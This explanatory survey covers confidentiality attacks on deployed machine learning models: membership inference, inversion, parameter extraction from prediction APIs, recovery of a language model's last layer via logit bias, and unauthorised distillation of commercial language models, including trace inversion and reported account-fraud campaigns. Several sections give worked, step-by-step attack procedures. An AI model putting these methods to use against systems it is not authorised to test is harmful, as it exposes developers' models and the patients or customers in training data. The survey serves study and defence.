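# Confidentiality attacks on deployed AI models: extraction, membership inference and inversion compared

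## What a deployed model can reveal

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a large collection of records, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until the errors become small. The developer then deploys the model so that people outside the development team can query it (send an input and receive an answer) or, in some cases, download it whole. A confidentiality attack uses this ordinary access to learn something the owner wanted to keep secret, without breaking into a server or relying on a malfunction. Usually the attacker collects answers and infers the secret from them.

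Three things may need protecting. The first is the model, whose parameters and design can take years of work and expensive computing to produce. The second is the training records, which may describe real patients, customers or employees. The third is the data users submit after deployment, such as a question typed to a chat assistant or a scan uploaded for a second opinion.

A hospital group might run three services. The first is a classifier, trained on the group's own patient images, that reads chest X-rays and returns a likely diagnosis. The second is a tool that lets doctors search patient notes by meaning instead of by keyword. It stores an embedding of every note, which is a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The third is a chat assistant for staff, a general language model that the group fine-tuned (trained further) on its own letters and records. The classifier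 puts the model and its training images at risk, the search tool puts the stored notes at risk, and the assistant puts all three kinds of secret (model, training data and stored data) at risk.

### What comes back with each query

How much an attacker can learn depends heavily on what the interface returns. In the table, the decision boundary separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another.

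| Output | What it is | What an attacker gains beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The one answer the model picks, such as "pneumonia" | Which side of the decision boundary the input lies on; little per query, but it adds up |
| Confidence scores | The probability the model assigns to each possible answer | A sense of how far the input lies from the boundary, and a hint of familiarity, since models are often surer about records they trained on |
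| Logits | The raw numbers behind those probabilities | The same information in a form closer to the model's internal arithmetic |
| Text | Whatever a language model writes | Possibly passages of training data, hidden instructions, or documents the system looked up |
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text before the final answer, often hidden from users | The steps as well as the result, which makes richer material for training a copy; also any private details the trace repeats |
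| Explanation | An account of which features mattered, or of the smallest change that would flip the answer | The slope or the position of the decision boundary near the input |
| Embedding | The list of numbers for a text or image | Much of the content, because search by meaning would fail without it |

An explanation of a model's output can reveal much more per query than a label. One common kind of explanation is the gradient, the amount by which the model's score moves when each input feature moves a little. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant: score = w·x + b. Its gradient is exactly w, so a single query reveals every weight. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations, describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A copy of the network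 reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

Security researchers usually sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, while a white-box attacker also sees its weights and internal values. Oksuz and colleagues object that "black-box" is far too broad, covering everything from a service that returns only labels to one that returns full gradients but hides its parameters. The objection seems right, given the digit experiment. The attacker's query budget and auxiliary knowledge also matter. The query budget is how many queries the attacker can make before cost, limits or detection stop them. Auxiliary knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand, such as similar data or part of a target's record.

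### The attacks and their names

Model extraction is building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its outputs. A rival firm that queried the hospital's classifier often enough might obtain a free substitute.

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has all or much of the record, but its membership can reveal something new about the person. If every training record came from patients with a rare disease, membership reveals that the person was diagnosed with it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that even for a model whose training data isn't limited to one disease, membership can disclose where someone received treatment.

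Inversion means reconstructing either training data or a user's input from what a model returns or stores. The two kinds of inversion call for different protection. In the older sense of the term, the attacker targets the training set and may recover only a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking face, rather than an actual record. In the other sense, the target is an input that somebody sent to the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Luo and colleagues, demonstrated on Google, Microsoft and IBM services, in which the attacker first studied how explanations vary with inputs and then inferred another customer's private data from that customer's explanation report. This kind of attack succeeds even if the model never trained on the person's record, so keeping a patient out of the training data does not protect the patient's notes in the search tool.

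The nearest thing to a standard vocabulary is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse as a category for generative systems. Integrity attacks make a model answer wrongly. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input, such as a stop sign that a car's vision system then reads as a speed limit. In a poisoning attack, someone plants bad examples in the training data. Both leave wrong answers that the model's owner can find, whereas every answer may be correct during a confidentiality attack.

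NIST classifies extraction, membership inference and reconstruction as "privacy" attacks, although traditional security taxonomies would say "confidentiality" and a stolen model need not reveal information about any person. NIST's "reconstruction" category covers three attacks that *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a Japan AI Safety Institute guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, treats separately: model inversion, data reconstruction and attribute inference (recovering one unknown field of a record whose other fields are known).

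The taxonomy lists one more privacy attack on predictive models, property inference, which seeks a fact about the whole dataset. An attacker might want to know what share of the hospital's training patients had HIV, without caring who they were. Researchers formalise this as a game in which a challenger trains two models on data with different shares of the sensitive group, and the attacker has to tell the models apart. Attackers have won some versions of the game with full access to the weights and others with only predicted labels. For a company that shares its models, the secret may be commercial, and *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) addresses this case. Techniques that hide individual records help little against property inference, because a proportion hardly depends on any one record.

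### Overfitting and memorisation

Extraction works to some degree on any model that gives informative answers. Attacks on training records also require the model to behave differently because a given record was in the training data.

Overfitting is the better-known cause. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define it through the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is:

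overfitting = average loss on new records − average loss on training records

If a model's loss is much lower on its training data than on new data, a low loss on a particular record suggests that the record was in the training data. Yeom and colleagues proved that such overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. For the second result, they constructed a sabotaged training algorithm whose models perform almost as well on new data as on training data, yet let anyone who knows how to query them determine exactly which records were used in training. Such sabotage is unlikely in practice, but an ordinary model that generalises well can also leak, because overfitting is measured as an average and the model can still retain information about individual records.

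A model's retention of information about individual training examples is called memorisation. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives an informal test: an algorithm has memorised an example's label if the model predicts that label when trained with the example but would be unlikely to when trained without it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues ran a test of this kind on patient data in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026). They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and for every patient compared the roughly 100 models trained on that patient's records with the rest.

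On a set of electronic health records, a patient's presence in the training data made a statistically significant difference to the prediction for 93.53% of training records when the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The figure was 3.61% for a neural network and 0.77% for logistic regression, a simple linear method. The team had tuned all three for the best performance on unseen data, so poor tuning does not explain the spread. Most of the significant differences were tiny. The effect also extended to records not used in training. Across the study's datasets, which included heart traces and chest X-rays, predictions for some patients' later records shifted by more than 70 percentage points because their earlier records were in the training data. Returning patients are common in practice. For example, Germany's national breast screening programme uses a model trained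 on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves.

Feldman argues that training a model not to memorise records may make it less accurate. Real datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, and when only one or two examples of a condition exist, there is no general pattern to learn. To get the next such case right, a model has to memorise those examples. This is a theoretical argument about near-optimal accuracy and does not show that every memorised record improves accuracy, but it does suggest that the people with the most unusual records bear the most risk. *TRAP* (2026) cites another study by Knolle's group that is consistent with this. In an audit of medical imaging models, the attack barely beat chance overall, but identified membership almost perfectly for some patients, disproportionately from under-represented groups.

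Memorisation is harder to define for language models. A model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen the answer in training or calculated it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore separate what a model retains about its particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. To measure only the first, they trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is about a five-hundredth of a bit per token, too little to store most of the text. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that membership inference on the average record will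 be unreliable for most modern language models, although they extrapolate from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Some records are again at greater risk than the average one. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that measured memorisation or extractability is higher for rare and duplicated sequences, and rises with model size and prompt length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reproduced people's contact details word for word. *TRAP* reports that fine-tuned models leak personal information at even higher rates. Judging by the capacity figure, this may be because a few thousand hospital letters are very little text for a model with billions of parameters. Of the hospital's services, the chat assistant is the main concern for this kind of leak.

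### Too many accurate answers

The underlying problem predates modern machine learning. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing information while preserving privacy* examined how much a database reveals if it releases only approximate statistics. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result with a table of n people. The attacker knows everything about each person except one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker may ask only counting questions ("how many people with this combination of traits have the disease?"), and each reply may be off by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a fraction of the whole group.

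Suppose the attacker asks every possible counting question, 2ⁿ of them, and then picks any assignment of secret bits that is consistent with all the replies. That guess is wrong for at most 4αn people. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the guess were wrong for more than 4αn people. Then it would contain more than 2αn errors of one kind, say people with the disease whom the guess marks as healthy.
2. One of the questions counts exactly those people. The true count is more than 2αn, and the count under the guess is zero.
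3. Both counts must lie within αn of the reply to that question, so they can differ by at most 2αn. That is a contradiction.

With 5% error, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets. Nobody can ask the 2ⁿ questions this attack needs about a real population, but Dinur and Nissim had a second attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to n and uses a standard optimisation method to solve for the bits. (The NIST taxonomy credits this efficient version to later work, but it is in the 2003 paper.) The second attack requires the error in each reply to be well below √n, which for 10,000 patients means well below 100.

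Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." They also warn that preventing near-complete reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. A database that answered every question from a random half of its records would prevent such reconstruction, since half the secrets would be missing, but it could still expose everyone whose record it used. Membership inference fits the same mathematics if the secret bit stands for whether a person is in the dataset. The reconstruction result led directly to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output. In machine learning, developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training.

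A trained model's answers depend on its training records only through its parameters, so no number of queries can reveal more about those records than the parameters contain. This limit does not apply to the parameters themselves, which are what an extraction attacker wants, or to a user's input, which reaches the model directly rather than through training.

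## Copying a model from its answers

How many queries an extraction attack needs depends on how good the copy has to be. A rival firm that wants its own chest X-ray reader needs a copy that performs the task well, even if it makes different mistakes from the hospital's classifier. Researchers call this goal accuracy. Another goal is fidelity, which means that the copy gives the same answers as the original, right or wrong. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to study the original through the copy, for instance to find scans that the original misreads. A copy can have one without the other. If the original and the copy are each right on 90% of scans, they could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of scans, depending on how many errors they share.

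Functional equivalence is stricter still. It requires the copy's full output, not just its label, to match the original's on every possible input, including inputs no real user would send. In practice, researchers allow some error. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by a relative error of at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

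Two models can have different parameters and still give the same output for every input. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing any output. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains that attackers who say they recover a model's parameters therefore aim for any network equivalent to the original.

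### Solving for the parameters

For the simplest models, extraction is school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this with logistic regression, which squeezes a linear model's score, w·x + b, into the probability of a "yes" (the constant b is called the bias):

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The squeezing step is reversible. Taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives back w·x + b, so each confidence score supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Suppose the secret model has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. Three queries are enough:

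| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the other two equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. With full-precision scores, the answer is exact. With the three-digit scores in the table, the attacker would get weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498, which are very close to the true values.

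A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns and needs d + 1 queries, which the attacker can choose in advance and send as one batch. Across the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, an attack cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set doesn't affect the price, so an attacker might need only a few dozen queries to copy a model that a developer paid to train on millions of records.

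The same team tested live services by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Models with a hidden layer are harder to copy because the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search numerically for parameters that reproduce the scores. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, one query per parameter produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.68% of ordinary test inputs and 97.23% of random ones. Five queries per parameter raised both figures above 99.9%.

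An attacker can copy a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests, even though it has no equation to solve. A precise confidence score identifies the leaf (the end point) that an input has reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes where the score changes, which reveals the tests one by one. On BigML, another prediction service, 1,150 queries recovered every path of a credit-scoring tree.

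### When only the label comes back

The obvious response is to return only the label and withhold the score. Extraction is still possible but takes many more queries, because each answer contains less information. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. For a two-class model that is at most one bit, whereas the scores Amazon returned in 2016 had 16 significant digits, or roughly 53 bits.

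The same secret model answers "positive" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The attacker can find where the answer changes along each axis by repeated halving. They query two points with different labels, then repeatedly query the midpoint and keep the half in which the label changes. Starting from an interval of length 2, eleven halvings locate the change to within about a thousandth. The label changes at x₁ = −0.25 on one axis and at x₂ = 0.5 on the other, so the weights and bias must be in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.5. This takes more than 20 queries instead of three, and the scale remains unknown, because a model with weights (4, −2) and bias 1 would give the same label everywhere, with different confidence scores.

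Lowd and Meek published a method of this kind in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their two-class models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Most attackers could still have afforded that many queries.

### Training a substitute

Line searches of this kind work for a single straight boundary. For anything more complicated, the attacker can treat the original as a free source of labels and train a substitute:

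1. Collect or generate some inputs, query the original and record its labels.
2. Train a model on these pairs.
3. Find inputs about which the substitute is least certain, which lie near its own decision boundary, and query the original on those.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

The third step is active learning, which queries inputs near the substitute's decision boundary. Inputs far from the boundary usually get the label the substitute already predicts, so querying them adds little information. On the two-class models, this procedure matched the original on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries, fewer than half as many as the Lowd–Meek attack needed. For linear models with several classes, it took about 26,000 queries to pass 99.9%, 100 times as many as solving equations from scores.

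Choosing queries helped much less with neural networks, where it barely improved on random queries. Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.16% agreement on test inputs with an average of 108,200 queries per network, but they doubted that an attacker would save money compared with paying for predictions. The networks were also tiny, with 20 hidden neurons.

An attacker may not need such close agreement, though. Tramèr and colleagues describe work from the same year by Papernot and co-authors, who settled for substitutes that agreed with the original about 80% of the time. Inputs designed to fool the substitute still fooled the original with high probability. High fidelity is therefore a poor test of whether a copy is dangerous, at least when the attacker's aim is evasion.

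Researchers have since looked for ways to get more from the same queries. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, found that the substitute's starting parameters matter, and that good starting parameters and a compatible architecture can produce copies that match the original neuron by neuron. The more familiar development is larger campaigns against commercial language models, which use the same method with written answers instead of labels.

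Substitute training, however, fits the copy to the original only on the inputs the attacker has queried, and doesn't guarantee that the two match elsewhere. Jagielski and co-authors, who introduced the division between these goals in 2020, argued that this makes learning-based attacks badly suited to functional equivalence. To achieve that, the attacker has to use the structure of the network.

### The last layer of a language model

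In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to commercial language models to recover only the last layer from the models' answers.

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

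logits = W · (hidden state)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The original LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. A logit vector therefore has 32,000 entries but only a few thousand degrees of freedom. In a miniature model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, every logit vector would lie on one flat plane in three-dimensional space, whatever the prompt. Anyone who collected enough vectors would see that they all lay on that plane and conclude that the width was two.

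The attack does the same in higher dimensions:

1. Send more than h random prompts and put the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Since Q equals W times the matrix of hidden states, its rank (the number of independent directions among its columns) is at most h, and in practice almost always equal to h.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation Q = U·Σ·Vᵀ, in which Σ holds the strength of each independent direction. Rounding errors make the surplus directions very weak instead of exactly zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. The number of directions before the drop is the hidden width.
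3. Keep those directions and compute U·Σ. This equals W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so it is the last layer up to a linear transformation.

No number of queries can determine W exactly, because adjusting the earlier layers to rotate the hidden states and applying the reverse rotation to W would leave every output unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on open models, where they could check the answers. It measured a width of 2,047 for a model whose true width was 2,048, and the correct 8,192 for the largest LLaMA. The only notable error was for the smallest GPT-2, which it measured at 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

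Commercial services did not return whole logit vectors. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias B to four tokens brought them into the top five beside the usual favourite. All five log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, so it cancels on subtraction:

logit of token − logit of favourite = (log-probability of token − log-probability of favourite) − B

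Working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gave the full vector, apart from a constant added to every entry. OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed that the widths were right:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
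| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. After the researchers disclosed the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive, so it no longer works as it did.

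The practical damage was small. Hidden width is a clue to a model's total size, which both companies had kept secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the layer itself and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. The result matters mainly because it showed that precise parameters can be extracted from a deployed language model, which nobody had done before. The attack relied on two convenience features that had looked harmless.

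### Recovering whole networks

Cryptographers have been extracting complete networks, starting with very small ones. Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space and bends wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. An attacker can use these bends, called critical points, to recover the weights.

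Suppose one neuron contributes 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) to the output. The attacker first finds a bend by moving along a line and watching for a change of slope. At the bend, the attacker takes a small step δ forward and the same step back, and computes

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

Everything linear cancels, including the contributions of all the other neurons, leaving 3·|2δ₁ − δ₂|. A step of 0.01 along the first axis gives 0.06 and the same step along the second gives 0.03, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step of 0.01 along both axes gives 0.03 instead of 0.09, so the weights have opposite signs and their ratio is 2 : −1. The attacker doesn't need their scale, because the next layer can absorb it. The attacker still has to work out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, using a separate procedure called sign recovery. Once the first layer is complete, the attacker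 can calculate its effect and repeat the process on the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 and recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. Later progress was smaller than it appeared, according to Liu and colleagues. A 2024 paper reported recovering 1.2 million parameters across eight hidden layers, but its experiments assumed that the attacker already knew the size of every weight and needed only the signs. When another team benchmarked the whole procedure, it failed beyond the third layer.

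Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. In deep layers, many neurons are inactive at any given bend, so the equations often leave some weights undetermined. Bends caused by later layers can also be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they recovered networks eight layers deep from queries alone. Each layer had only eight neurons, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. By the (ε, δ) definition, the copy is good but far from perfect, because δ is large.

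The attack also relies on strong assumptions. The attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and receives the complete raw output, computed with 64-bit precision. Several papers from 2026 each relax one or two of these assumptions.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, that doesn't require knowing the architecture. A neuron in such a network takes input from one small patch of the image, so the weights recovered at a bend are zero everywhere outside that patch. The size and spacing of the patches reveal the layer's design. The method identified the architecture of every network the team tested, both from raw outputs and from labels alone.

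Recovering the parameters of deep networks from labels alone remains very difficult, because the attacker cannot observe bends in the output and has to look for bends in the decision boundary instead. Biswas and colleagues combined partial parameter recovery with training on labels, and their copies of two networks for CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark, agreed with the originals 56% and 58% of the time. The experiments relied on gradients, hidden values and true weights read from inside the original, which no real attacker would have. Their smaller tests also show that close agreement is weak evidence of accurate parameter recovery. When they removed the sign search's access to the true weights, the recovered signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals.

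In 2026, research on copying models through queries extended to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their distinctive component is attention, which mixes information between tokens, usually through several "heads" working in parallel. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proved that queries can recover the parameters of a single head, but that with several heads, different parameters can produce identical behaviour. Queries therefore can't, in general, recover the original parameters of multi-head attention, but *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gave a method for using them to build an equivalent model.

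Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) achieved the largest result so far in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovering a complete Transformer block with 1,049,088 parameters. The attacker sees the output of attention only after a second network has processed it, and so has to separate two unknowns. One of their techniques is to end the input with a vector of zeros. This makes every attention score zero, so each head gives all tokens equal weight and the heads' combined effect reduces to a single matrix, which the attacker can work out first. The attacker can then recover the second network, then the individual heads, and finally adjust all the recovered parameters together to match the observed outputs.

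The attack used between 0.25 and 0.5 queries per parameter, which is possible because each answer is a vector of 256 numbers. The error in the copy's output was negligible at 64-bit precision and at most 0.8% in BF16, a 16-bit format common in real machine learning systems.

This is still far from a commercial language model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why exact recovery did not extend to such models: they take tokens as inputs, use activations other than ReLU, contain attention and related components, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision. They call exact recovery "high-fidelity", a stricter meaning of the term than agreement on labels. The 2026 attacks have made progress on activations, attention and precision, though on small synthetic models.

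The inputs are a harder obstacle. Zheng and colleagues let the attacker submit any list of real numbers as a token, but a customer of a language model can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and so can't take the tiny steps these attacks use. Their attacker also reads the block's output directly. In a real model, that output would pass through dozens more blocks, and the customer would see only text or a few probabilities. Lin and co-authors published an attack on several layers at once in November 2026, but it needed the final hidden vector for every input token, and its experiments used 128-bit arithmetic on small synthetic models.

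## Distillation of commercial language models

A rival can copy a commercial language model's abilities without access to its parameters by training a substitute on the model's written answers instead of on labels. Developers call this distillation, with the original as the teacher and the substitute as the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner hasn't agreed to it.

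In its original form, distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible token. A customer of a commercial service usually sees only text, so the student learns to predict that text one token at a time. The loss for each token is

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student model gives the teacher's token a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. When training raises that probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Text carries less information per token than the teacher's full probabilities would, but anyone with an account can collect it.

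### From prompts to a student

A typical project has five steps:

1. The distiller chooses a skill, such as debugging code, and gathers thousands of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning traces if it can get them.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly formed.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest.
5. Reinforcement learning may follow. The student attempts new tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

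A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of having Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a rubric and using the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. A grade contains far less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own attempt, so it can correct mistakes the student makes.

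The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists five methods of distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. Three of them target the "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace.

| Method | What the distiller asks of the teacher | What the distiller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exfiltration | To solve hard problems and show the reasoning | Worked solutions to train on |
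| Chain-of-thought critiquing | To criticise and improve a draft piece of reasoning | Corrections, and clues to how the teacher organises its reasoning |
| Chain-of-thought autograding | To grade another model's answer and explain the grade | The criteria behind good judgements |
| Prompt generation for reinforcement learning | To answer prompts that the student also answers | A training signal: a third model learns to tell the two sets of answers apart, and the student trains until it can't |
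| Synthetic data generation | To answer carefully selected prompts | Pairs of questions and answers |

All five have legitimate uses. A software team that uses a model to grade its own chatbot sends much the same requests as a distiller, so a provider can rarely recognise distillation from a single query.

### What the student learns

Distillation transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several much smaller models and released them openly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested one with 1.5 billion parameters in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. It scored 81.4% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 91.6% for R1. On JEEBench, which covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics, it scored 32.6% against R1's 87.1%. The distilled model's small size probably explains part of the gap, but a distiller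 evidently can't assume that success on one kind of problem carries over to another.

Anthropic believes that reasoning ability transfers more broadly. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes internal research in which a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. The report gives no figures for this finding.

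Safety behaviour is less likely to transfer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models may learn little or none of their teacher's safety training. In February, Anthropic said illicitly distilled models were "unlikely" to keep its safeguards; by September, it said the safeguards do not transfer. That is certainly true of filters that check requests and answers on the provider's servers, because the student never receives them. Refusals, however, can transfer if the distiller asks harmful questions and keeps the refusals in the training data, but a company collecting coding answers has little reason to do so.

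The distiller chooses which behaviour to copy, and can also request behaviour the teacher doesn't normally show. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

### Reconstructing hidden reasoning

Reasoning traces generally teach a student more than answers alone, so commercial services hide them and show at most a short summary. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do without the original traces by training a model to write plausible replacements. They call the method trace inversion:

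1. Take an open reasoning model, called the surrogate, whose traces anyone can read. Collect its traces for 10,000 problems and have another model summarise them.
2. Train an inversion model to produce the full trace from the problem, the summary and the answer.
3. Query the commercial model on 10,000 different problems. Give the inversion model its answers and summaries, and collect the traces it writes.
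4. Fine-tune a student on the reconstructed traces and the commercial model's answers.

One problem was to find how many soldiers to add to a platoon so that it divides evenly into groups of 7 and of 12, and the answer was 82. The inversion model wrote a long monologue that worked towards 82, including doubts and checks on platoons of 2, 86 and 170. The target's real reasoning may have been quite different, but that doesn't matter to the attacker as long as the student improves.

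The team's commercial target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173 for 10,000 queries. The student in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The weak surrogate is the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model described above.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| The target's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
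| The target's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training on reconstructed traces improved the student much more than training on the target's visible output did, but the last two rows are weaker evidence of theft. R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and training on R1's freely available traces gave the same JEEBench score without any queries to OpenAI. The weak surrogate better represents an attacker with no comparable model of its own. In that case, students trained on reconstructed traces scored 10 and 12 percentage points higher than those trained on the surrogate's own traces, but only 2 and 3 points higher than the student had before any training.

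An earlier version of the paper, which targeted GPT-5 mini, reported larger gains. On MATH500, the student scored 77.6% instead of 56.8%, and on JEEBench it scored 42.3% instead of 11.7%. The lower figures are the student's scores after training on answers and summaries, which had made it worse. Compared with the untrained student's scores in the table, the gains are about 6 and 14 points.

A separate test used R1 as the target, so that the team could compare reconstructed traces with real ones. With the weak surrogate, the student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, a gain about half as large as the one from R1's real traces. When R1 was both surrogate and target, the reconstructed traces sometimes worked better than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because R1's traces contain dead ends, whereas the inversion model is given the answer and produces more direct reasoning. The method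 barely improved the student's programming, and a second student, based on Llama, became worse at it.

*TraceForge* (2026) extends the idea by generating traces in the style of the student's own model family. A critic model learns to distinguish that family's genuine traces from generated ones, and its feedback trains the generator. Again, the aim is to produce traces that train the student well, whether or not they resemble the teacher's hidden reasoning.

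### The campaigns and who attributes them

OpenAI has complained publicly about unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported attacks on their services. According to Lawfare, Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that Chinese companies got access through resellers running large networks of fraudulent accounts. In February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to three companies. Its September report covered seven companies.

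| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
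| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

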